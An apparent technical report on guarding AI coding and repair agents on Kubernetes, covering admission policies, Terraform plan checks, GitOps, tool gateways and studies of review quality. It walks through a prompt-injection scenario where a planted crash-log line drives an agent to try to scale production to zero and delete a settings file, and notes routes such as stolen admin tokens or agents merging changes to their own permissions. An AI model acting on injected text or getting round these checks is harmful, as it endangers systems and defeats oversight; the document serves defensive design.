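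Gatekeeper and Kyverno are policy engines that run in the cluster and receive requests through webhooks, so they share the webhooks' strengths and weaknesses. Gatekeeper rules usually use Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, while Kyverno policies are Kubernetes objects. Kyverno can also verify the signatures on container images. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* argues for such engines on the grounds that most built-in controllers do one fixed task and users can't modify them. Podala Narasimha writes his main rules for agents as a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy and suggests the engines for teams that want a larger policy library. This division seems sensible because the few rules that must always hold then don't depend on another service.

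### Who can change the policies

Admission policies are normally objects in the cluster, so anyone with the right permissions can delete them. Other policies can't prevent this. Kubernetes exempts admission configuration from policies and webhooks created through its API, because a faulty rule could otherwise block its own removal. The agent's RBAC permissions therefore must not include write access to admission policies, their bindings or webhook configurations.

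The data that a policy depends on needs the same protection. If a replica limit comes from a ConfigMap, an ordinary settings object, an agent that can edit the ConfigMap can raise its own limit. The binding should also refuse requests when the ConfigMap is missing. An example policy in the Kubernetes documentation skips its image check for any Deployment labelled `exempt`, but anyone who can edit the Deployment can add the label. Exemptions should depend on something the agent can't change, such as the caller's identity.

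These measures still leave policies exposed to administrators, and to an agent running with an administrator's credentials. Kubernetes 1.36 introduced admission policies that the API server reads from files on its own disk (Kubernetes, 2026). They take effect before the server accepts its first request, and nobody can remove them through the API. They can also protect ordinary admission policies from deletion. The server won't start if a file is invalid, but if a later edit is invalid, it keeps using the previous version.

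The feature reached beta in August with version 1.37. Policies and webhooks defined this way have limits: the policies can't read parameters from the cluster, the webhooks need a fixed web address, and each copy of the API server needs its own files. On a managed service the cloud provider runs the API server, so customers can use the feature only if the provider offers it. The feature nearly meets Anderson's requirement that the subject of a check can't alter it, as long as the agent can't reach the control plane's disk.

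### Pod Security Standards

Kubernetes also has ready-made rules for pods, called the Pod Security Standards. They have three levels (privileged, baseline and restricted), and a label on each namespace selects the level to enforce. The admission controller that applies them is on by default.

Podala Narasimha recommends the restricted level for namespaces that contain agents, their tools or sandboxes. This level stops pods from running privileged containers, using the node's own network or process list, or mounting the node's files. Without these limits, a compromised pod can easily take over its node. The staging namespace needs the same level, because the agent can change what checkout's pods run.

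Enforcement applies to pods but not to the Deployments that create them. If the agent adds a forbidden mount to checkout's Deployment, the API server stores the change and then rejects the new pods. The agent sees a success message and has to find out why no new pods appear. Teams should turn on the Kubernetes option that returns a warning when an agent submits such a Deployment.

The Pod Security Standards don't restrict which program a pod runs or which service account it uses. A pod can satisfy the restricted level and still use checkout's cloud role to delete files. The agent also must not be able to change namespace labels, because they set the level.

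### The agent-guardrails policy

Podala Narasimha's example policy, `agent-guardrails`, applies when a service account in the `agents` namespace creates, updates or deletes a Deployment or StatefulSet (a similar object for programs that keep data). It also applies to the scale subresources of both. The policy has three rules:

- Agents may not change workloads in the `agents` namespace or in any namespace whose name starts with `kube-`.
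- Agents may not delete workloads.
- Agents may not set the replica count to zero.

The API server would evaluate requests about checkout in staging as follows:

| Request | Namespace rule | Deletion rule | Replica rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the Deployment to three replicas | Passes | Passes | Passes | Accepted |
| Update the Deployment to zero replicas | Passes | Passes | Fails | Refused |
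| Delete the Deployment | Passes | Fails | Passes | Refused |

The replica rule passes on a deletion because of the first part of its expression:

```
request.operation == 'DELETE' || !has(object.spec.replicas) || object.spec.replicas > 0
```

A deletion request contains no new object, so the expression would cause an error without its first part. The middle part accepts any object without a replica count. This is harmless for a Deployment, because Kubernetes sets a missing count to one before admission. The scale subresource uses a different object, whose definition omits the count when it is zero, so a request to scale to zero through that subresource may reach the policy with no count and pass.

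The rule's mistake is to treat a missing value as safe. This version requires a positive count instead:

```
request.operation == 'DELETE' || (has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0)
```

Podala Narasimha presents his policies as illustrations and says he hasn't reported adversarial tests of them. A team that adopts this policy should test both routes.

Even with that fix, the policy accepts an increase to 500 replicas or a cut from 50 to one, and it doesn't check the image, the service account or the settings.

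### Changes made under another identity

The policy checks only who sent the request to the API server. In Podala Narasimha's own architecture, a tool server sends the agent's changes using its own service account in another namespace, so the API server would skip the policy as written. His list of components says that admission policies should match tool identities as well as agents, but the example omits tool identities. His log-line scenario, in which admission control catches what a misconfigured gateway let through, depends on matching them.

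Adding the tool server's account to the policy's match condition closes this gap:

```
request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:') ||
request.userInfo.username == 'system:serviceaccount:agent-tools:kubernetes-server'
```

An agent's action can also lead to a change by some other identity:

| Agent's action | Who makes the resulting change | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
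| Updates a Deployment | Kubernetes controllers create the new pods | Pod rules that apply to every caller |
| Edits an autoscaler | The autoscaling controller changes the replica count | A rule on the autoscaler's minimum |
| Deletes a namespace | A controller deletes everything in it | RBAC, by withholding that permission |
| Gets a change merged into a GitOps repository | The GitOps controller applies it | Review before merging, and rules for the controller |
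| Acts for a user through impersonation | The API server treats the request as the user's | Rules that apply to every caller |

The autoscaler has become more important since Kubernetes 1.37, which allows scaling to zero by default (Kubernetes, 2026). An autoscaler with a minimum of zero can now remove every copy of an idle service if it measures demand by something other than processor or memory use, such as queue length. This saves money on batch jobs. For checkout, carelessly setting the minimum to zero could cause an outage if the demand measurement is faulty, and a policy that covers only Deployments wouldn't check the agent's edit to the autoscaler.

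Elsewhere in the paper, Podala Narasimha recommends impersonation, in which a tool server can have the API server evaluate a request under the user's identity. RBAC then applies the user's permissions, and the audit log records both identities. But a policy that checks for the agent's username won't match, because the request is evaluated under the user's.

The team can apply the replica rule to every caller in the namespaces where a service must stay up, so that it holds whichever component makes the change. The rule would also stop engineers from shutting down the service for maintenance, so the team would have to exempt a few named identities. A policy limited to agents causes less disruption, but the team has to update it whenever they add a tool server.

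### Protecting individual fields

The staging repair needs one more rule, because the agent could change checkout's program or service account while correcting the file name. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can compare the proposed Deployment with the current one:

```yaml
validations:
- expression: >-
    object.spec.template.spec.?serviceAccountName.orValue('') ==
    oldObject.spec.template.spec.?serviceAccountName.orValue('')
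  message: "Agents may not change a workload's service account"
- expression: >-
    object.spec.template.spec.containers.map(c, c.image) ==
    oldObject.spec.template.spec.containers.map(c, c.image)
  message: "Agents may not change a workload's images"
```

This fragment is for updates to Deployments, because a scale request contains neither field. The agent can see from the messages which part of its change to remove.

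The two expressions still don't cover everything that determines what runs. A Deployment can override a container's start command, add containers that run before the main one, or load a script from a ConfigMap. A team that writes rules against each of these has to anticipate every field that could cause harm, including those added in future versions of Kubernetes.

### ARBITER: a short list of permitted actions

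The alternative is to let the model choose from a few permitted actions. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a system that repairs Kubernetes services when they respond too slowly. A planner, either fixed rules or a language model, receives a summary of the evidence and returns one action with a named target. The model has no authority to change the cluster, and a separate controller checks the proposal and carries it out.

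| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Add replicas | One |
| Increase processor allocation | 0.1 of a processor |
| Evict a pod so that it restarts elsewhere | One pod |
| Restore the previous image | No added capacity |

The controller also rejects actions on protected targets, changes that would exceed the namespace's resource quota, and evictions that would leave too few pods running. It limits how many repairs can run at once. When it adds a replica or processor capacity, it first saves the old values and restores them if the pods stop being ready. It does not monitor evictions or image changes in this way.

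None of the four actions can change a service account or scale a service to zero, so the system needs no rules against those changes. They can't correct a file name either, so ARBITER couldn't perform the staging repair unless the team wrote an action for it, such as one that sets checkout's settings file to a name that exists in the bucket. Writing an action for each repair suits faults that recur, but people often give coding agents problems that nobody has seen before.

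Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested the system on a four-node cluster, mostly with a benchmark social network of about 25 services. They compared it with Kubernetes' standard autoscaler, which adds replicas when processor use rises.

| Fault | ARBITER | Autoscaler |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty image, ten runs | Restored the old image in all ten | Added replicas of the faulty image in five runs and did nothing in the other five |
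| Slow service behind the front end, five runs | Chose the right service in all five, with fixed rules and again with Anthropic's Sonnet model | Never chose the right service |
| Another program overloading the node, five runs | Evicted one pod safely in all five | Could only add replicas |

ARBITER took about 80 seconds to fix a faulty image. When the image slowed the service without using more processor time, ARBITER sustained 398 of 400 requests per second, while the autoscaler sustained 183.

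The autoscaler lacked the evidence and actions needed to fix these faults, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the safety checks. Choosing the right action also didn't always make the service faster. In the second test, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 2.39 seconds in the median run with fixed rules, 3.12 seconds with the autoscaler and 4.39 seconds with Sonnet. In the third test, ARBITER was slightly slower than the autoscaler by the same measure and handled fewer requests.

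A separate test ran the validator on 78 recorded model outputs and 11 deliberately bad inputs, such as unknown actions, excessive amounts and malformed text. The validator accepted 77 of the recorded outputs, refused one that asked for three replicas, and rejected all 11 bad inputs. It was designed to reject such inputs, so the test confirms that it works as intended. The test doesn't measure how often a well-formed action would do harm because the evidence was false or the model misread it. The experiments didn't test human review either, because the researchers' test program approved every plan that passed validation.

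ARBITER enforces its limits in its own controller, but the controller's service account needs permission to patch Deployments. If the controller has a bug or someone steals its token, RBAC would let that account change any field. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy for the account could also enforce the most important limits, for instance by comparing the old and new replica counts and rejecting any increase of more than one. Another admission policy should stop the planner from changing the field that records approval.

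### What admission control doesn't check

Even well-written admission rules apply only to changes that go through the API server:

| Action | Why admission control misses it | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a secret or a log | Read requests skip admission | RBAC |
| Renaming a file in the settings bucket | The request goes to the cloud provider | Cloud IAM |
| Sending data from a running pod | An ordinary connection doesn't involve the API server | Network policy |
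| Running commands in another pod | Admission can refuse the session but doesn't check commands sent through it | RBAC, by withholding that permission |
| Calling a node's kubelet directly | The kubelet has its own API | The kubelet's authentication and authorization |
| Starting a container from the node itself | The node's container software can do this without the API server | Pod Security Standards, a sandboxed runtime and restricted access to nodes |

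The kubelet is the program on each node that starts and monitors pods. Kubernetes 1.36 made finer-grained permissions for the kubelet's API stable, so a monitoring tool no longer needs broad access to the kubelet to read measurements (Kubernetes, 2026). An agent that diagnoses faults should get the same narrow access. If a program escapes to a node and uses the kubelet's credentials, the NodeRestriction admission controller limits the changes it can make through the API server to that node's own object and the pods assigned to that node. NodeRestriction isn't on by default, so a team that runs its own control plane should check that it is enabled.

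Admission control also evaluates each change separately. Ten approved requests to add one replica each have the same effect as one request to add ten, although a resource quota can limit the total. An agent that restarts a failing service every minute sends requests that are each acceptable. Stopping it requires a component that counts requests, such as the gateway in front of the tools.

A policy can require an approved image with a valid signature, but the signature shows only who signed the image. If the image contains faulty code that the agent wrote, the API server will still accept the Deployment.

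## Code the agent writes and other systems run

When the API server accepts an image that contains faulty code, the code runs with the permissions of the service it belongs to. Suppose the agent adds a clean-up routine to the checkout service, whose cloud role can delete files in the settings bucket. A bug in that routine could delete files that the agent could not delete with its own read-only role.

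Much of a coding agent's output is text that another program executes later:

| What the agent writes | What runs it | Permissions it runs with |
|---|---|---|
| A test or build script | The build pipeline | The pipeline's tokens and secrets |
| A change to a Deployment's configuration | The GitOps controller | The controller's service account, often with wide access to the cluster |
| A change to an infrastructure file | A tool such as Terraform | The pipeline's cloud role, which may be able to delete whole databases |
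| Application code | The service itself | The service's own cloud role and network access |

Like Hardy's compiler, each of these programs has its own permissions and acts on a file that somebody else supplied. Narrowing the agent's role doesn't help, because cloud IAM receives a valid request from the pipeline or the service. The team has to control what enters the repository and what each program may do with it.

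### A one-line change that deletes a database

Suppose an auditor asks the team to encrypt checkout's database, which runs on Amazon RDS, AWS's managed database service. The team describes its databases in Terraform, a tool that reads configuration files and creates, changes or deletes cloud resources to match them. The agent adds one line, `storage_encrypted = true`. RDS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would delete it and create an empty, encrypted one. Terraform's role allows this even though the agent itself has no permission to delete databases.

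A careful team would put several checks between the commit and the deletion:

1. The agent pushes its change to a separate branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge that branch into the main one. The team has protected the main branch, so the code host refuses direct pushes to it.
2. The pipeline runs `terraform plan`, which lists the changes Terraform would make without making them. It uses a plan role that can only read.
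3. A policy check reads the plan and fails if it contains a forbidden change.
4. A reviewer who didn't request the change reads the edited line and the plan, then approves or rejects the pull request.
5. After the merge, the pipeline makes a new plan from the main branch. Once a person approves that plan, the pipeline applies it under a separate apply role.

The new plan is necessary because other people may have merged changes in the meantime. Terraform can save a plan and apply exactly that plan, and it rejects a saved plan if Terraform's record of the infrastructure has changed since. Only the job on the main branch should be able to write the saved plan file, because anyone who can replace it can choose what Terraform applies.

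Deletion protection on the database is a useful backstop because RDS blocks the deletion no matter who approved the plan, unless someone has turned the protection off first.

### Separate identities for planning and applying

The plan role must have few permissions because planning happens before review. Terraform runs plug-ins while it plans, and a configuration file can make it start other programs, so an unreviewed pull request partly determines which code runs under the plan role. Terraform's record of the infrastructure also often contains passwords in plain text. The plan job should therefore have read access to only one environment and restricted outgoing connections. When an agent wrote the change, the team can also require a person's approval before the job runs.

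The cloud provider also needs a way to tell the two jobs apart. GitHub, which hosts repositories and runs build pipelines called workflows, can give each job a signed, short-lived token. The job exchanges the token for cloud credentials, much as a workload in a cluster does with workload identity. On AWS, the apply role's trust policy could include this condition:

```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
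    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
      "repo:shop/infrastructure:environment:production"
  }
}
```

The `sub` value identifies the repository and an environment, which on GitHub is a named deployment target with its own rules. If the condition accepted any token from the repository, a workflow on the agent's branch could obtain the apply role without a merge. Naming the environment in the condition prevents this only if the environment accepts jobs from the main branch alone, because `sub` doesn't include the branch here. Organisations can change the token's format, so the team should check the condition against a real token.

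### Checking the plan instead of the file

Terraform can export a plan as structured data, which a policy engine can test. This rule, in the Rego language that Gatekeeper also uses, rejects any plan that would delete a database or a storage bucket:

```rego
package terraform.plan

import rego.v1

protected := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_s3_bucket"}

deny contains msg if {
  some resource in input.resource_changes
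  resource.type in protected
  "delete" in resource.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [resource.address])
}
```

Terraform records a replacement as a deletion plus a creation, so the rule rejects the encryption change. A scanner that reads only the configuration files, looking for weaknesses such as unencrypted storage, would flag the old file and pass the agent's version, which enables encryption.

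Plan checks have gaps as well. Some values are unknown until Terraform applies the plan, and a plan that replaces a program with a new version shows little about what the new version does. The rule above also does not cover any resource type that its author left off the list.

### GitOps and signed images

Podala Narasimha prefers to change the cluster through GitOps rather than directly. He gives agents "propose" tools, which open a pull request or prepare a dry run, alongside "act" tools, which change something immediately. His GitOps tool server can only open pull requests. Once a pull request is merged, a controller such as Argo CD or Flux applies the configuration.

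A merged file can change any namespace that the controller has permission to change. To limit this, a team can give each repository a separate controller identity that can change only the namespaces that repository deploys to. The team can also apply the admission rules for agents to that identity.

Image signing protects the step between building a program and running it. The pipeline builds an image from the main branch, computes its digest (a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes) and signs the digest. Admission control accepts only images with a valid signature from that pipeline. This blocks images that the agent built and uploaded itself, or that somebody swapped in the registry. Podala Narasimha suggests Sigstore's cosign for signing and Kyverno for checking, and the large cloud providers have equivalents, such as Binary Authorization on Google Cloud. The agent must not be able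 to use the signing identity, so it must not control the workflow that signs.

According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature on a commit shows that it came from GitHub's coding agent and that nobody has tampered with it. Before the agent signed its commits, it couldn't work in repositories that require signatures. The signature helps investigators trace a mistake to the agent, which they can't do from the cloud provider's log because it records only the pipeline's role. GitHub also recommends exporting its audit logs, in which a session identifier connects events to one run of an agent.

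### Changes the agent must not approve

An agent that can merge a change to its own permissions effectively has the new permissions, after a short delay. The same holds for its network rules, the admission policies that apply to it and the pipeline definitions that run its code. In Anderson's terms, the check is no longer tamperproof, because the agent it constrains can change it. The agent may propose such changes, but a person has to approve them.

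On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file lists who must approve changes to which paths, if the branch's rules require code owner approval. GitHub uses the version on the branch being merged into, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewers. But once merged, it can remove them for later pull requests, so the file also needs to list an owner for itself.

Protecting a workflow file isn't enough if it calls other files that the agent can edit. The workflow may run a build script that loads a library from another directory, and a change to either the script or the library can change what the job does. Podala Narasimha recommends that the platform team manage the links between service accounts and cloud roles as code. It is simpler to keep those definitions, the plan policies and the deployment workflows in a separate repository, where the agent has no write access, than to list every sensitive path in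 a shared one.

The agent also needs its own account on the code host. With a developer's login, it can approve a pull request that a colleague or another agent opened, and the approval counts as the developer's. If the developer is an administrator, the agent may also be able to turn off branch protection.

### GitHub's limits on its own agent

GitHub applies several of these principles to Copilot cloud agent, its own coding agent:

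- The agent can push to only one branch, and branch protections and required checks apply to it.
- It can't mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it.
- The person who asked for the change can't approve it either. Without this rule, one developer could write a change through the agent and then approve it alone.
- By default, workflows don't run on the agent's changes until a person with write access has approved them.

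GitHub can also run the agent automatically, on a schedule or after an event. It attributes that work to whoever set up the automation, and that person can't approve the result.

Requiring approval before workflows run addresses the risk that another system will later execute the agent's code. Workflows may have access to secrets and repository permissions, so GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the directory that holds workflow files. But waiting for approval delays the agent's test results, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to skip it (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Skipping approval is reasonable if a workflow runs tests without secrets, but dangerous if it can deploy.

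GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) made another human step optional in September. It announced a preview in which Copilot's reviewer, previously limited to comments, can formally approve a change. Approvals are off by default, and administrators can restrict them to certain file paths. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub's list of limits for the coding agent requires a human to review and merge its work. A team that turns approvals on should still test whether Copilot's approval can satisfy the review rule on a pull request that Copilot wrote, and should exclude sensitive paths from approval whatever the result.

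### AWS's author-time and build-time controls

In August, AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* divided the controls on agent-written code by when they apply. Author-time controls apply while the agent works and include standing instructions, a reviewed specification that lists what must not change, narrowly scoped tools and scans in the editor. Build-time controls apply after the commit. The pipeline scans for secrets first, because that scan uses the fewest resources, and then for flaws in the code, its dependencies and its infrastructure files. The build stops if any of these scans produces a critical finding.

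AWS also labels each control as deterministic, model-based or human. Deterministic rules suit conditions that somebody can write down, while a model can judge whether a change stayed within its specification. AWS doesn't want an agent to review its own code, and it prefers that the reviewer use a different model, because two sessions of the same model can miss the same problems. People approve changes after the scans and again before production. AWS warns that people who are sent every change will start approving by reflex.

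The division is useful for planning, but timing alone doesn't determine how hard a control is to bypass. In Kiro, AWS's coding tool, instructions and hooks are files in the repository, where an agent may be able to edit them. A build-time scan is no safer if the agent can edit the workflow that starts it. For the database, an author-time instruction to check whether a setting forces a replacement could prevent a failed build, but the team would still need the plan check in case the agent doesn't follow the instruction.

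### How well reviewers catch faults

Podala Narasimha lets agents open pull requests without prior approval, even for production, because a human reviews and merges each one. He concedes that an agent influenced by an attacker could propose subtly harmful changes, and that only the quality of the review protects against them.

The most direct test of that quality is a small study, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which gave 36 people short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault that the supplied checks didn't detect, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

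Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 28 of those they ran only generic checks or checks for a different problem. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal that, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. Targeted checks produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases, but participants overlooked it in five of them.

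The 39% rate is weak evidence about professional review. Only seven participants called themselves advanced programmers, and they fixed 57% of the faults, compared with 17% for beginners. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and one participant admitted to checking less because the stakes felt low. The weak link between confidence and success may apply to professionals better than the rate does, but this study isn't enough to establish that.

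Participants had much less trouble when a check failed visibly, which is another reason to test the plan. With such a test, a harmless-looking line fails the build with the message "would be deleted", and the reviewer doesn't have to know how RDS handles encryption.

Models can review code too. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 265 past changes that introduced real vulnerabilities in projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The best model found 78% of the flaws and the weakest found 32.5%, while all eight missed 23. These results are better than they look, because the projects had merged all of these changes. In 68% of the misses, however, the model reported a problem in an affected file but explained it wrongly, so a developer who trusted the explanation might fix the wrong thing. The study doesn't give a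 false-alarm rate, because the changes may contain other, unrecorded flaws.

Some faults break only unwritten rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted errors such as always dividing an annual insurance premium by 365 days, when the industry's convention is to use the actual length of the year. Models caught between 0% and 100% of the errors, depending on the model and on how much the code hinted at the convention. Each experiment used only five functions, so the range is more informative than any single figure.

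### More changes than reviewers

Agents also produce more changes for people to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

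The company's revert rate stayed flat, so quality didn't visibly collapse. But the revert rate is a coarse measure that doesn't capture outages or security flaws, and an over-broad permission can go unnoticed for years.

Open-source projects show a similar reliance on automation. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, and only AI reviewers on 59% of the rest. In repositories that also had pull requests by people, a person took part in reviewing about as many of the agents' pull requests (about 30%) as of the people's (31%). Some human review may also go unrecorded, as when an owner reads a change in an editor. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's pull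 requests.

Agent-written code is not worse than people's in every respect. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), 0.9% of agents' pull requests contained a suspected hard-coded credential, compared with 2.2% of people's, although Claude Code's rate was 3.3%. The author's identity is therefore a poor guide to how closely a change needs reading. A better guide is what the change can damage and whether anyone can undo the damage.

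GitOps helps most with changes that the team can undo. If the agent puts the wrong file name in checkout's Deployment, reverting the commit restores the old name within minutes, and the history shows who approved the change. A quick review is enough for changes like this. But reverting the encryption change would make Terraform delete the new database and create another empty one, and the original data would still be gone unless the team had a backup. For changes like that, the team should require the plan check and approval from someone who knows the database, even if smaller changes then get less attention.

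## How the layers work together

Any two controls, such as a plan check and a human reviewer, can miss the same bad change. Adding a control helps only if harmful requests have to pass through it and it doesn't fail for the same reason as the others.

### A destructive request in production

Suppose staging and production are separate namespaces in one cluster. The repair agent can connect only to its model and to an agent gateway, a proxy that checks each tool call. Its service account has no permissions in the cluster, and its cloud role can only call the model. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the useful credentials. The Kubernetes tool server can change checkout's Deployment in staging only, and the storage tool server's role can only read the settings bucket. The admission policy covers both the agent's account and the Kubernetes tool server's account.

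This time, somebody has planted a line in the crash log attributing the missing file to production. The agent acts on this line and tries to stop checkout in production and delete the settings file that production reads.

The agent first asks the gateway to scale checkout to zero in the production namespace. The gateway rejects the request because the agent may scale workloads only in staging, and never to zero. The agent then asks to delete the file, and the gateway rejects this too because the agent may use the storage server's list and read tools but not its delete tool. Finally, the agent writes a script that tries to contact the API server and the storage service directly, and network policy blocks both connections.

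Now suppose a mistake makes one of the layers allow everything:

| Layer that allows everything | What still stops the shutdown | What still stops the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | RBAC, then admission control | Cloud IAM |
| Network policy | The gateway for tool calls, RBAC for the script | The gateway for tool calls, cloud IAM for the script |
| RBAC | The gateway, then admission control | RBAC plays no part |
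| Admission control | The gateway, then RBAC | Admission control plays no part |
| Cloud IAM | Cloud IAM plays no part | The gateway |

The shutdown has to pass three checks when sent through the gateway, but the deletion has to pass only two, because the storage service doesn't use RBAC or admission control. Counting a team's layers therefore overestimates how well they protect any one request. If losing the file would be worse than an outage, the team should add protection against deletion, such as an explicit deny in the bucket's policy.

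The results also change if the agent finds a cluster administrator's token in an old file. Its script doesn't need the gateway, RBAC lets an administrator do anything, and an admission policy written for agents doesn't match the administrator's username. Only network policy still stops the shutdown. An admission rule that applied to every caller would add a second check.

### The seven-layer framework

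Podala Narasimha arranges the controls for an agent on Kubernetes in seven layers, with governance rules that apply across all of them:

| Layer | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | A separate service account and cloud role for each agent, with the user's authority attached to requests |
| 2. Authorization and admission | RBAC, admission policies and Pod Security Standards |
| 3. Execution isolation | A gVisor or Kata sandbox for generated code, new for each session |
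| 4. Network | Default deny with a short list of permitted destinations |
| 5. Tool mediation | The agent gateway |
| 6. Data and secrets | Credentials kept in tool servers, redacted logs, and a separate agent that reads untrusted content |
| 7. Detection and response | Kernel monitoring, alerts from audit logs and a way to shut the agent off |
| Governance | Human approval, limits on autonomy, and budgets |

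He then lists ten threats and judges which layers are the primary controls against each and which only support them:

| Threat | Primary controls | Supporting controls |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions that change the agent's goal | Admission, gateway, data, governance | Identity, network, detection |
| Harmful use of a legitimate tool | Admission, gateway, governance | Detection |
| Confused deputy | Identity, admission | Gateway, detection |
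| Malicious or altered tools | Gateway | Admission, isolation, network, detection, governance |
| Generated code that escapes its container | Isolation, detection | Identity, network |
| Theft of data or credentials | Network, data | Identity, gateway, detection |
| Poisoned long-term memory | Data | Identity, isolation, gateway, governance |
| Runaway actions | Gateway, detection, governance | Admission |
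| One agent posing as another | Gateway | Network |
| Actions that nobody can trace | Identity, gateway, governance | Detection |

At least two layers defend against each threat, and no threat is countered by the model's good behaviour alone. But the design relies heavily on the gateway, which helps against nine of the ten threats and is the only primary control against two. If the gateway failed, only network policy would hinder an agent posing as another agent.

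The paper reports no measurements of attack success rates, latency or cost. Podala Narasimha calls the matrix his own assessment and leaves the experiments to future work. A team can use the matrix to find missing controls but not to estimate the remaining risk.

The governance rules set how much the agent may do without a person, depending on the environment and the type of tool:

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
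|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading a log | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose, such as opening a pull request | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges |
| Act, such as restarting a service | Automatic | Notification | Approval |
| Destroy, such as deleting a workload | Approval | Approval | Refused by admission control |

Podala Narasimha suggests that teams start by having the agent observe and propose actions in production, then extend its autonomy one type of action at a time as evidence accumulates. Budgets limit its tool calls, changes, model tokens and spending. A circuit breaker hands the incident to a person after repeated failures or refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that raised the alert. He considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker.

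### How a gateway checks arguments

A list of permitted tools isn't enough, because the same scaling tool can add a copy of checkout or shut it down. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway identifies the agent and the user, then sends a policy engine the tool's name, its arguments and details of the session. The engine allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. A rule for the repair agent could look like this in Rego:

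```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
  input.agent == "repair-agent"
  input.tool == "k8s_scale"
  input.args.namespace == "staging"
  is_number(input.args.replicas)
  input.args.replicas >= 1
}
```

The default refuses any call that fails one of these conditions. This includes a call with no replica count, the kind of gap found in the agent-guardrails admission policy.

When a call needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows a person the requester, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval applies only to that tool with those arguments, so the agent can't use it for a different action, and it expires.

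A gateway's standard rules may not do this. The paper names agentgateway, an open-source project, as one way to build the layer. According to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, the rules can use the tool's name, the server that provides it and the caller's identity, but not the arguments. In one version of the page, the arguments are available only in access logs, after the call. Another version describes a separate policy on the route that can check them beforehand.

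Jausovec (2026), in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*, sends each call to an external service that can reject it based on its arguments. He notes that rules that match only tool names can't distinguish a deployment to staging from one to production. As with an admission webhook, the team must decide what happens to calls when that service is down, and he recommends refusing them. He also warns that if a team writes only deny rules, the agent can use any tool the server adds later.

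A gateway can also hide forbidden tools from the model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested three models on 200 tasks that tempted them to use a forbidden tool. With written instructions listing the permitted tools, the models still chose a forbidden one in 4% to 37% of tasks. A proxy that hid those tools and checked every call guaranteed a rate of zero. The experiment forced the models to pick some tool, and two of the three were small open models, so the failure rates for written instructions may not apply to current coding agents.

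The choice of gateway matters too. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways on 524 tasks. Some gateways list every tool, while others let the agent search for the tools it needs. With the stronger of two models, both designs did about equally well on ordinary tasks, but attacks through malicious tools succeeded less often when the agent had to search. Neither this benchmark nor Uppala's tested rules about tool arguments, so the case for those rules still rests on reasoning about the design.

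Any check before a tool call also works only if it is invoked. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) states this condition for its own authorization system. Network policy meets the condition for the repair agent by blocking every route to its tools except the one through the check.

Podala Narasimha deliberately repeats some of the gateway's rules in admission control. The gateway can refuse a call earlier and has more context, such as who asked for the change and whether anyone approved it. However, it checks the arguments the agent sent, which the tool server then turns into a request to the cluster. A bug in the server, or someone who stole its token, could produce a request that the gateway never approved. Admission control checks the actual object just before the API server stores it.

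### A harmful change that every layer permits

Suppose the settings bucket holds one checkout file for staging and another for production. The agent has to correct the file name in staging's Deployment, and it picks production's file, which contains the address and password of the production database. Staging's nightly tests start by emptying the database they are connected to, so the next run deletes the company's orders.

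The gateway allows the change because it uses a permitted tool in the right namespace. Admission control accepts it because the image, service account and replica count haven't changed. Checkout's cloud role is allowed to read all of checkout's settings. Staging and production use the same database server, so network policy allows the connection. The autonomy tiers don't help either, since they require only a notification in staging, on the assumption that a mistake there can harm only staging.

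Every layer worked as configured, but all the policies had the same gap because nobody had written down that staging must not use production's settings. Separate buckets and database servers would close the gap, but someone would first have to recognise the problem.

### The arithmetic of independence

If the gateway, RBAC and admission control each independently missed, for example, 10% of harmful requests, only 0.1% would get past all three, because their miss rates multiply.

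Now suppose that two of those ten percentage points come from one shared cause that disables all three layers. In the other 98% of cases, each layer misses a share *q* independently:

```
0.02 + 0.98 × q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.0816
combined miss rate = 0.02 + 0.98 × q³ ≈ 0.0205, or 2.05%
```

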